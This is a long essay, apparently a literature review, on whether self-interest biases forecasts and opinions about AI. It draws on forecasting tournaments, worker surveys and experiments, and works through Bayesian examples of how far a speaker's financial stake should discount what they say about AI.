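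Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, estimated how long each forecaster could expect to live, and compared the two dates:

- gap = predicted year of AI − expected year of the forecaster's death

If the law were true, most gaps would be slightly below zero. If two people aged 30 and 60 made predictions in 2000 and could both expect to live to 80, the younger would have predicted about 2045 and the older about 2015. Each extra year of age would bring the forecast about a year closer.

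Armstrong and Sotala found no such cluster. They found that over a third of the forecasts gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' forecasts looked much like everyone else's. The younger and the older person in the example would both probably say "around 2020".

That is fairly good evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but the 95 predictions came from people who chose to publish a date, and the test did not examine financial interests. Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that twenty years may be convenient for a different reason. It is near enough to attract attention and may also be close to the time left in a forecaster's career, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong. But people might also say twenty years when they have no idea. By Bostrom's standard, the forecasts of Anthropic's staff are inconvenient, since anyone can check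 in 2030 whether AI has made a Nobel-level discovery.

### Who has been wrong so far?

Forecasts whose outcomes are now known are the best check on all three explanations. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks to humanity, with rewards for accuracy. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the participants on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts did about equally well.

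Every group underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it the most. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports the probabilities each group had assigned to four outcomes that occurred. Three were scores on standard tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and comprehension of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

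| What happened | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. Treated as four yes-or-no questions, these forecasts average 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, so both groups would have done better by tossing a coin. (That is harsher than they deserve. These are the questions that surprised people most, and a single mistake about the pace of AI would spoil all four answers.)

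So the people with the least at stake in AI made the largest errors. Better information explains this well, but self-interest could explain it too. Someone who always predicts fast progress because it suits them will look well informed for as long as progress is fast. Cases in which AI fell short would help separate the two explanations, but the scored questions on AI contain few of them. The results do rule out self-interest so strong that it made the experts overestimate AI progress.

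Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's participants rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, superforecasters' ratings rose by 0.39 points and experts' by 0.20. The information account predicts that outsiders will move towards insiders in this way as evidence arrives.

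Both groups may still underestimate how fast AI is improving. In the 2026 survey, they forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four fifths of the increase that the experts expected by December had arrived within three weeks.

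AI researchers forecast later dates for mathematics than one would expect from people trying to talk up their own field. In late 2023, Grace and a larger team surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years (about 2045), and of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 (about 2050).

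Mathematicians' forecasts would be very useful here, because mathematicians have both a livelihood and an identity to defend. If they had been even more sceptical than AI researchers, their scepticism might have come from denial or from a better grasp of how hard the problems were. No large survey of their forecasts from before 2026 seems to exist. The LEAP survey included a question in August and September 2025 about how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem, but mathematicians were not among its four groups of experts.

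FRI's survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters provides partial evidence on this question. FRI asked them about several AI milestones, including when AI would match a strong team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts said this would not happen before 2030, but AI had already done it by early 2025. Their error flattered human specialists in a skill close to their own, but self-interest isn't needed to explain it, because superforecasters in 2022 also underestimated AI on tests unrelated to their work.

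### Shareholders, former staff and academics

None of these surveys compares forecasters who own shares in an AI company with those who don't, which would be the most direct evidence on whether financial interest affects forecasts. Anthropic's report treats its staff as one group. LEAP distinguishes industry from academia, but an academic may consult for a company and an industry researcher may have sold all their shares. METR's survey included 129 academics and doctoral students and 48 founders and managers, but it asked mainly about present gains. METR would like to repeat the survey inside the large AI companies, and suggests asking managers instead of individual employees.

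Former employees are informative because they keep much of their inside knowledge but lose some of their stake in the company. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose his shares as a result. (OpenAI later said it would let former staff keep them.) His forecasts were still among the fastest of any well-known forecaster. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that he and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

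Kokotajlo gave up money and kept his forecast, so it is hard to argue that he believes it for the money. But one case is weak evidence, and people who leave in protest are an unusual sample. They may leave because they expect dangerous AI soon, which would be another selection effect. Kokotajlo's reputation also depends on fast timelines, because he led the widely read scenario *AI 2027*.

Following the same people as they change jobs would give more convincing evidence. LEAP plans monthly surveys until 2028, and some of its members will surely join or leave AI companies in that time. If it recorded their employers and shareholdings, it could show whether members start predicting faster progress before they join, which would suggest selection, or only afterwards. A change afterwards could come from financial interest or from what they learn at the company. To separate the two, researchers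 could look at staff who sell their shares but stay in the same job, since they see the same models every day but have less to gain from them. Staff who have lost faith are probably the most likely to sell, so researchers would also need their forecasts from well before the sale.

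## Does fear for one's job change wider views of risk and policy?

A translator who expects AI to take her job might also think it will damage the economy or weaken democracy, and she might want the government to slow it down. None of these views follows from her fear alone, and many workers who fear for their jobs don't hold them.

### Threats to oneself and threats to the country

Most surveys ask about one kind of threat or combine several. *What is Work For?*, by Julian Jacobs of the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, measured personal and societal threat separately in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The personal index covered how likely people thought AI was to replace or greatly change their job within ten years, and how they expected it to affect the number and quality of jobs in their industry. The societal index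 covered how they expected AI to affect jobs nationally, the economy, politics and the country in general.

Jacobs also grouped workers by what they valued most about having a job. Those who cared most about status scored high on personal threat and low on societal threat. Those who cared most about pay and benefits scored highest on societal threat. British and American workers thought AI was worse for society than for themselves, which resembles the own-other gap, but Danish and Indian workers thought the opposite. (The Indian sample came from an online survey and 77 percent of it had a degree, so it can't represent the country's workforce.)

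These comparisons need some care because half of the personal index measures how likely a job is to change, not whether the change would be bad. An Indian programmer who expects AI to transform her job and looks forward to it would still score high on those items.

The same ambiguity may explain why workers who thought AI was more likely to replace their job were *less* pessimistic about its effect on national politics.

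| What workers valued most | Share of workers | Difference in political pessimism for each standard deviation of job risk | Among those expecting replacement, share expecting AI to improve job availability in their industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 26% | −0.08 | 23% |
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | −0.19 | 44% |
| Community | 23% | −0.22 | 48% |
| Status | 17% | −0.30 | 54% |

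(The third column is also in standard deviations, and the shares exclude workers whom Jacobs couldn't classify.)

About half of the status-driven workers who expected AI to replace them also expected it to be good for the availability of work in their industry. They may have pictured moving to a better job. The link between job risk and a favourable view of AI was strongest in the groups where this hope was most common, but four groups are too few to prove much. When Jacobs instead measured the threat by how much harm people expected to jobs in their industry, the link reversed, and those who expected more harm were more pessimistic about politics. Some of that reversal may come from people who rate all of AI's effects as bad.

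Jacobs stresses that the data can't show what causes what. Someone who is impressed by AI may expect it both to replace them and to benefit the country. A worker who expects to lose their job may find comfort in thinking that everyone else will gain, a form of motivated reasoning. Or people who are already gloomy about politics may blame AI for problems unrelated to their work.

### Do job worries come with other fears?

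People who fear for their own job don't reliably fear for other people's jobs. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) reports an early 2019 survey of 5,147 people in the US and Germany who were working or looking for work. It covered robots and other digital technologies as well as AI. More than half expected these technologies to raise unemployment, and around 90 percent expected them to affect some groups worse than others. Just over a quarter were worried about becoming unemployed themselves within five years.

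People's worries about themselves, total employment and inequality were only weakly correlated, and the characteristics of a person's job predicted only the first. A translator's job might therefore make her fear for her own income without changing her view of what automation will do to the country.

The connection between fear for one's job and wider views may be stronger now that people have seen more of AI. In Anthropic's August 2026 survey, people who expected AI to be able to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, but the survey did not measure what they feared.

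Fear of AI in general also seems distinct from expecting to lose one's job to it. In *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) report a November 2024 survey of 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the UK. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "AI scares me" and how much they agreed that AI would entirely replace their job role. Japanese respondents agreed more than British ones that AI would replace them (3.6 against 3.2), but agreed less that it scared them (4.5 against 4.9).

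The two answers can't have been close substitutes within each country, either. Pickering and colleagues checked how much their measures overlapped. Their figures imply that the other measures, including fear, optimism and trust in institutions, could together predict at most 30 percent of the variation in the job answers in Japan and 46 percent in the UK.

In both the UK and Japan, people who found AI scary trusted it less. People who expected AI to replace them tended to trust it slightly more in Japan, but there was no clear link in the UK. Pickering and colleagues suggest that people in an ageing country with too few workers may see automation as a necessity. A simpler explanation is that people partly took "trust" to mean confidence in AI's competence, since anyone who thinks AI can do their whole job must think it is fairly competent.

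"AI scares me" could refer to anything from faked videos to human extinction, so this is only indirect evidence about fear of catastrophe. In 2019, fear for one's own job was only weakly related to fear for other people's jobs, so a strong link with fear of extinction would be surprising. If a poll did find one, economic threat would not necessarily be the cause. A translator who believes AI will soon outperform people at almost everything has a reason to expect both unemployment and catastrophe. A retired translator with the same belief has the same reason to expect catastrophe, despite having no job to lose. Comparing people who agree about how capable AI will be but differ in what they stand to lose would show whether economic threat has an effect of its own.

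### Forecasts that hardly changed what people wanted

If economic threat drives policy demands, people who learn that AI could take their jobs very soon should want more government help. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 US adults, as described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three forecasts that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060.

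The fieldwork was in March 2024, so the earliest date was less than three years away. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), participants read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace people in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. They then estimated when machines would automate their own job and other people's, and reported how confident they were and how much they worried about losing their job. They also rated several policies, such as limiting automation, funding retraining and providing a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

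The forecasts made people expect automation slightly sooner and, taken together, increased concern about unemployment caused by technology. But they did not change support for any of these policies. The nearer forecasts generally had no more effect than the distant one, and only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing one's job.

Menon and Zhang suspect that people found 2060 more believable than 2026. This is plausible, and doubting the 2026 date wasn't unreasonable, since two years later the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected nothing comparable before 2050.

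But ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the worry was about losing a job within the next decade, which credibility can't easily explain. Someone who fully believed the 2060 forecast would have had little reason to worry more about the years before 2034. Perhaps the 2060 forecast just made people think about automation, while the 2026 one seemed so far-fetched that readers dismissed the whole text. The result could also be due to chance, since the study compared three forecasts on several outcomes. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found each forecast, so the credibility explanation remains a guess.

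The study could also have missed modest effects on policy views. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. For a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, comparing one forecast group with the control group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points. Combining the three forecast groups lowers the detectable difference to about 6.5 points. The study could easily have missed a rise of 3 or 4 points in support for retraining, though that would still be a small response to news that most professions might soon disappear.

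People may also have had trouble applying the forecast to themselves because it listed threatened professions rather than giving a figure for their own occupation. In an experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues, seeing such a figure raised German workers' concerns and their plans to retrain.

### Experiments that did change demands

Personal information seems to have more effect on policy views too. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh surveyed a representative sample of American workers about their fear of losing their job to robots or AI. Fearful workers were more likely to want higher taxes and more government handouts, and to intend to join a union or retrain. These are only correlations, but the researchers also told workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation, and this affected the levels of taxation and handouts they preferred.

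In another experiment, run in 2025, Anelli and colleagues showed workers a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the video changed workers' support for policies that restrict the technology, such as an automation tax or AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This difference makes sense if workers want to keep their jobs more than they want compensation for losing them. But Menon and Zhang also asked about limits on automation, so the choice of policy can't be the only reason their forecasts had no effect.

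Jeffrey's *Automation and the Future of Work* found that as people felt more vulnerable to automation, their support for redistribution stayed the same or fell. Rhetoric that made people see the resulting inequality as unfair did increase support for several redistributive policies, especially among the more educated. This rhetoric portrayed the rich as benefiting from automation at workers' expense, according to *Automation and the future of work*, a summary by the British research institute IFOW.

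Ladreit (2022) reached a compatible result in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*. Reading a story about automation did not make Americans more supportive of government intervention, partly because they didn't regard automation as particularly unfair to workers. They thought firms were justified in automating. Battiston and colleagues also cite research in which politicians gained less support by promising to protect workers from automation or AI than by promising to protect them from offshoring. Voters seem to find it harder to say who has wronged a worker replaced by software than one replaced by cheaper labor abroad, even if both workers end up equally poor.

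This helps explain why Jeffrey's result differs from Menon and Zhang's. Learning when a harm may arrive gives people no reason to think that someone is to blame or that the government could do anything about it. Jeffrey's rhetoric gave people someone to blame. It may have worked by changing their values or what they noticed, without changing what they believed AI could do.

### When the same information has opposite effects

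An average effect of zero on policy views can result from people changing their views in opposite directions. Arntz and colleagues told a random group of respondents about a study that found robots had caused no overall loss of employment in the countries examined. This reduced concern about rising unemployment by an average of 0.15 standard deviations.

Its effects on policy demands depended on what people already thought about technology. Optimists wanted less government intervention after reading it. People with neutral views wanted somewhat more, though this effect was weaker. Pessimists didn't change their demands, even though their concern about unemployment fell the most.

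That is hard to explain if people's policy demands depend only on how much danger they see. The pessimists may have wanted intervention mainly because of inequality, which the information did not cover. The neutral group's reaction is stranger. Perhaps some of them had thought it pointless to help workers whose jobs were doomed, and changed their minds when they learned that the jobs might survive.

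In October and early November 2024, Battiston and colleagues tested political messages in a much larger survey experiment, with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of automation and AI, and others read nothing. Each politician also promised policies that suited their outlook, so the pessimist, for example, promised to protect workers.

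| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | no significant change |

(All figures are differences from people who read no statement, 64 percent of whom wanted intervention.)

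The statements changed what people wanted, but apparently not by making them fear for their own jobs, since the groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought they were to lose their job to technology. Participants seem to have been thinking about the country's workers rather than themselves. The promise in each statement may also have mattered, because it gave participants a politician's argument for intervening to protect workers as well as a prediction, whereas Menon and Zhang's participants read only predictions.

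Motivated reasoners should resist messages they dislike, but here the opposite happened. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention only among pessimists, while the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. This may be partly because people who already agreed with a statement had less room to move towards it. These results also conflict with an earlier one from Arntz and colleagues, in which reassuring news changed the policy demands of optimists but not pessimists. The results may differ because one experiment used a politician's speech and the other an academic finding, or because the experiments were five years apart.

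People in occupations highly exposed to AI may have reacted differently from everyone else. Overall, the statements led people to favour a balanced petition over the optimistic and pessimistic ones, but they increased polarisation among people in these occupations. This is one of the few signs in these experiments that people's stake in AI affects how they respond to political arguments about it. But the researchers compared many subgroups, so the difference could be due to chance.

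None of these effects seems to last long. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views. Stated support is also a poor guide to action. Nearly 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3 percent did.

### Beliefs about AI and political parties

Workers in jobs that machines could do don't always want the most protection, so economic threat doesn't seem to shape policy views directly. IFOW's *Technological risk and policy preferences* summarises a study in which workers' objective risk of automation did not correlate with wanting the government to slow technological change or redistribute income. Golin and Rauh, who measured fear instead, found strong correlations with policy views. Workers can't act on a risk they don't know about, and most German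 workers' guesses about their own occupation's risk were far from the experts' scores.

People's views of how AI affects the whole economy are a better guide to their wider views of risk and policy than fear for their own jobs. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the US and Canada by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used a statistical method to sort respondents into four groups with similar patterns of answers.

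People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay or stop job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some systems. More optimistic people preferred to help workers adapt through education, retraining or financial support. These beliefs were also associated with party preferences, and Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily exploit the division.

The alignment with party may reflect a different motive, since a voter who already favours regulating business has a reason to believe that AI will harm workers, whether or not their own job is at risk. In the 2019 survey by Arntz and colleagues, left-wing Americans were more worried than right-wing Americans with similar jobs and backgrounds, by 0.2 standard deviations about unemployment and 0.5 about inequality. The researchers found no such pattern in Germany. Because jobs don't explain the American gaps, a study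 that compared a mostly left-wing profession with a mostly right-wing one could mistake political views for an effect of economic threat.

But party loyalty may shape views of AI without motivated reasoning, if people pick up their views from politicians and news sources they trust. Or the belief may come first, and someone who expects mass unemployment may support the party that promises to prevent it. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

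It is also unclear how firmly the two sides have formed. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between left-wing and right-wing people's reactions to the statements about AI. They suggest that parties have avoided the subject partly because voters respond to it moderately. The experiment ended just before the 2024 US presidential election, and opinions could harden quickly if the parties took clear positions.

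Fear for one's job may lead some people towards populist parties, but here too the evidence conflicts. Golin and Rauh found that fear of automation was strongly related to populist attitudes and voting intentions among American workers. In Jacobs's survey, workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them were no more likely to plan to vote for a right-wing or populist party. Many of those workers expected AI to benefit their industry, so they may have felt little need to protest.

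### Job losses and trust in democracy

People who don't fear for their own jobs might still lose confidence in a political system that seems to let AI destroy jobs. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) first examined a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI replaced more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, after adjusting for other attitudes and characteristics.

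According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, the data came from 2021, before ChatGPT. The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, where 3 was neutral, so Europeans as a whole leaned only slightly towards the view that AI destroys jobs.

The researchers then ran experiments with 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the US. Some participants imagined a future in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and others imagined the opposite. Those who imagined job losses reported less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to engage politically with AI. The effect was very large in the UK, and the US results showed the same pattern.

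The experiments compared a bad future with a good one and had no group that read about neither, so they can't show how much of the difference in trust came from each. Imagining mass job losses may have lowered people's trust, or imagining plenty of new jobs may have raised it. People may also have been judging the imaginary government in the scenario. It is reasonable to lose trust in a government that stands by while unemployment soars, and this need not mean that news stories about AI are damaging trust today.

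The finding about political engagement is also hard to reconcile with the petition experiment, in which the optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign but the pessimistic one did not. The politician in the pessimistic statement promised to protect workers, so people may have felt that something could be done. If so, hopelessness might explain the difference better than fear. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* acknowledges that the study did not focus on the exact psychological mechanisms.

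The researchers told participants what to imagine and then measured their views of democracy, so none of these results shows that participants held false beliefs about AI or believed what suited them.

### Wanting protection without misjudging AI

A worker who demands protection from AI may be acting out of self-interest, but that doesn't mean self-interest has shaped their beliefs about AI. Two people can agree about what AI can do and still want different policies because they have different amounts to lose.

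Suppose a government proposes that only human translators may translate court and medical documents. A translator who cared only about her own income would compare the cost to her with what she could expect to gain:

- expected gain = chance of losing her income × income at stake × share of it the rule would save

If the translator earns €40,000 a year, thinks there is a 40 percent chance of losing all of it to AI, and expects the rule to save a quarter of that income, her expected gain is 0.4 × 40,000 × 0.25 = €4,000 a year. If the rule costs each taxpayer €50 a year, she should support it. An accountant who agrees with her about AI but needs no translations should oppose it, because he would pay €50 and gain nothing.

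The translator's support for the rule is very weak evidence of her opinion of AI. She would expect to gain €100 from the rule even if she thought her chance of losing her income was only 1 percent, and she would break even at 0.5 percent. She could support it whether she thought AI translation was excellent or so poor that only a foolish client would use it. She could also support restrictions on sentient AI without believing that any AI feels.

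Motivated reasoning would mean that her stake changed the 40 percent itself. Researchers could test for this by promising a random half of translators full compensation for any income they lost to AI. If only self-interest were at work, this half would support the rule less but keep the same opinion of machine translation. If their opinion of the software changed too, their stake must have been affecting it, provided the promise gave them no new information about AI.

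The experiment that showed workers videos of AI doing their core tasks offers some evidence that workers don't simply deny what AI can do. The videos changed their support for restricting the technology, and people who refused to believe that AI could do their work would have had no reason to change their minds. A milder bias is still possible, because Battiston and colleagues' account of the experiment doesn't include how much workers' estimates of AI's abilities changed.

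One result from Jacobs's survey looks like self-interest but can be explained without bias. Jacobs asked workers what share of their salary they would accept as a guaranteed income in exchange for leaving their job, with offers rising from 60 to 120 percent. Among those who accepted an offer, workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them settled for less, by about 2 to 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of perceived risk.

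A salary that may soon disappear is worth less than a safe one, so these workers had good reason to accept a lower offer. Someone with a 30 percent chance of losing their whole salary next year can expect 70 percent of it on average, and might sensibly take a guaranteed 70 percent. Jacobs notes that general pessimism could also explain why people both expect to be replaced and settle for less. But a worker who dealt with the threat by denying it would have felt that the salary was safe and held out for more.

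## How much should a speaker's stake count against what they say about AI?

Most people can't test whether software translates contracts well, so they rely on what others tell them. A translator who says it translates them badly will keep more clients if they believe her, and the company that sells the software will lose sales. A listener may wonder how much to believe either of them, even if neither is lying.

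### The argument from interest

The usual reason for trusting such speakers less goes like this:

- The speaker gains if people believe the claim.
- People who stand to gain from a claim tend to judge it less accurately, or report their judgement less honestly.
- So the claim deserves less trust than it would if it came from someone with nothing to gain.

Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* defends a similar argument about sincere people. One example is a billionaire who has been convinced by fairly sophisticated arguments that income tax is theft. Motivated reasoning would have led him to this belief, so it would be a coincidence if fair reasoning had led him there too. Such a coincidence is possible, but it becomes less plausible when a person's opinions keep matching their interests, or when people on both sides of a dispute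 believe what suits them. Worsnip concludes that the billionaire should be less confident in his belief, though he needn't always give it up.

Some philosophers disagree and think only the evidence matters. On their view, if the billionaire's arguments are good, he can ignore how convenient they are. Worsnip replies that motivated reasoning feels like following the evidence, so the billionaire can't tell by introspection whether he has judged the arguments fairly.

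The argument is harder to apply to AI because what a speaker gains isn't always clear. A translator might win clients by saying that AI can't do her job, or win legal protection by saying that it soon will. It is also unclear how much a stake distorts judgement. The payments in Qiao's urn experiment had only a small average effect, but a career is a much larger stake than those payments.

### What a stake can't refute

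Suppose the translator presents a contract in which the software reversed the meaning of a clause by leaving out the word "not". Her income doesn't affect whether the word is missing. Dismissing her example because of her income would be the genetic fallacy, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines as arguing for a conclusion based solely on its origin. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. The dream was not evidence for or against the ring structure, which chemists had to test.

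A stake matters more when the speaker is asking for trust. If the translator says only that she has seen hundreds of bad machine translations, listeners have to rely on her judgement, memory and honesty. *The Genetic Fallacy* compares this to trusting a chess computer. People who can't tell whether a move is good may still trust it because they know how the program chooses moves. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) argues that the psychological origins of belief in God would be irrelevant if there were incontrovertible evidence that God exists, but that they matter without it. Nobody can yet check a forecast of what AI will do in 2030, so it is more like a belief in God than a missing "not" in a translation.

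Evidence that anyone can check may still be misleading. The contract proves that the software made one serious mistake, but the translator may have searched two hundred contracts to find it. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues at Boston University argue that the demand for criticism of AI leads critics to present accurate but incomplete information. The translator's stake is therefore a good reason to ask how she chose the contract, but no reason to doubt that the software made the mistake.

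### What a biased opinion is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much weight to give a biased opinion. Suppose a threatened worker would say "AI can't do my job" with a probability of 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. A disinterested judge would say the same with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.5. The table shows what a listener who starts at even odds should conclude, assuming that each speaker says either that AI can do the job or that it can't. (All the numbers are invented.)

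| Speaker and statement | Probability of saying it if AI can't do the job | Probability of saying it if AI can | How sure the listener should be that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker: "AI can't" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Judge: "AI can't" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Worker: "AI can" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Judge: "AI can" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 89% |

The worker's denial is still weak evidence that AI can't do the job, since it raises the listener's confidence in that claim from 50 to 60 percent. A listener who concludes that AI probably *can* do the job has overcorrected. That conclusion would make sense only if workers were more likely to deny it when the denial was false. This is possible, because people whose jobs AI doesn't threaten have little reason to bring the subject up.

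A worker's admission that AI can do the job is much stronger evidence than the same worker's denial. Its ratio is 4 because the worker would rarely say it unless it were true. It could even be stronger evidence than the judge's opinion. People tend to look harder for flaws in conclusions they dislike, so the worker might almost never admit it by mistake. If the probability of a mistaken admission were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the ratio would be 20 and the listener should be 95 percent sure. For example, one of the translators whom Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed praised AI's Sanskrit definitions, and that praise deserves more weight than the same praise in an advertisement.

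It can be hard to tell whether a statement really goes against the speaker's interest. Kumar and colleagues cite a prediction by Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Such a forecast may alarm regulators but also please investors.

### The people who know the work best

Workers with a stake in a job usually know more about it than people without one. Suppose a neutral outsider who knows little about translation would say "AI can't do this job" with a probability of 0.6 if it were true and 0.5 if it were false. That ratio of 1.2 should move a listener from even odds to about 55 percent sure. If hearing the same claim from a threatened translator would make the listener 60 percent sure, the translator's biased opinion is slightly stronger evidence than the outsider's unbiased one.

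Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the people with the most expertise also have the most to lose, which can compromise their judgement. They cite the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. The comparison is good, but it doesn't justify ignoring taxi drivers. A taxi driver may be a poor judge of whether a city should allow Uber but still a good person to ask whether Uber's drivers know the streets.

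Expertise can sometimes offset a bias. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, discusses a man at a school music contest who says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and who turns out to be Aksel's father. It seems reasonable to discount his opinion. But if he is also a professional judge, trained not to favour his own students, being Aksel's father is no longer enough to show that he is biased. Ballantyne suspects that people seldom look for such facts about those who disagree with them.

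A translator's training is only a partial safeguard against bias, because it teaches her to find mistakes but not to judge a competitor fairly. Her list of the software's errors therefore deserves more trust than her overall verdict. She may also know translation better than she knows the software. Kumar and colleagues note that many critics have used only AI models that are several years out of date.

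The content of a complaint can also help in judging it. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes reasoning from the best explanation of why people hold a belief to whether it is likely to be true. If many translators, working separately, say that software mishandles the same kind of clause, the best explanation may be that it does. A shared fear for their income could explain why they all criticize the software, but not why they all pick the same kind of clause.

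### When everyone has a stake

Kumar and colleagues consider how self-interest may shape beliefs on both sides of the debate about AI. They suspect that AI executives have come to believe their own hype, and they think many intellectuals and artists accept weak arguments against AI because it threatens their income and status. They add that this motive doesn't refute the arguments, which they then examine directly. They count academics like themselves among the threatened, so their defence of AI tools goes somewhat against their own interest, though provoking colleagues can also attract attention.

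Organisations that warn about AI have a stake too. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu work at Mechanize, a company that ultimately aims to make it possible to automate all valuable work. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about this danger.

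In January and February 2026, readers discussing *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, argued at length about each side's financial interests. Nick Laing found the essay's arguments reasonable but had trouble reading them in good faith because of Mechanize's business model. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and might lose its donors if they announced that the risk was low. Thomas Kwa answered that these salaries were modest for the AI industry, while Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

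Two sides can both have a stake but not an equal one, as Kwa's reply shows. But nobody knows how much more a possible billion dollars distorts judgement than a salary does. Barnett thinks people overestimate the influence of money and underestimate that of friends and colleagues.

A commenter called David T pointed out that MIRI's salaries were very high compared with research jobs outside AI, so people on both sides had a financial reason to believe that AI is very important. This shared incentive makes their agreement weaker evidence than listeners often assume when opponents agree.

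Barnett also replied that he had formed his main views before he had a company to profit from them, and pointed to hundreds of comments, posts and arguments from at least 2023 onwards. This is good evidence, since a stake can't create a belief that came before it, though it can still make someone reluctant to give that belief up. Another commenter, Nick K., added that people may sacrifice a lot to keep a consistent story about themselves, so even a belief that works against someone's interests can be motivated.

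Yudkowsky described an attempt to prevent this problem. A donor had given him cryptocurrency, as he understood it partly so that he would feel freer to speak his mind or change it. He also said he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told the main funder, who had expected the institute to pursue powerful AI as fast as possible, that it might first have to work out how to make AI safe. In the early 2020s he declared that this technical work would not be finished in time and that MIRI would mostly warn the public instead. Telling a funder something unwelcome is close to a statement against interest, but neither change required him to say that AI mattered less than donors thought.

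The exchange also shows how arguments about motives can distract from what an essay says. One commenter asked Laing which parts of the essay he thought were motivated reasoning. Bouchard later complained that only one comment so far had addressed the essay's substance.
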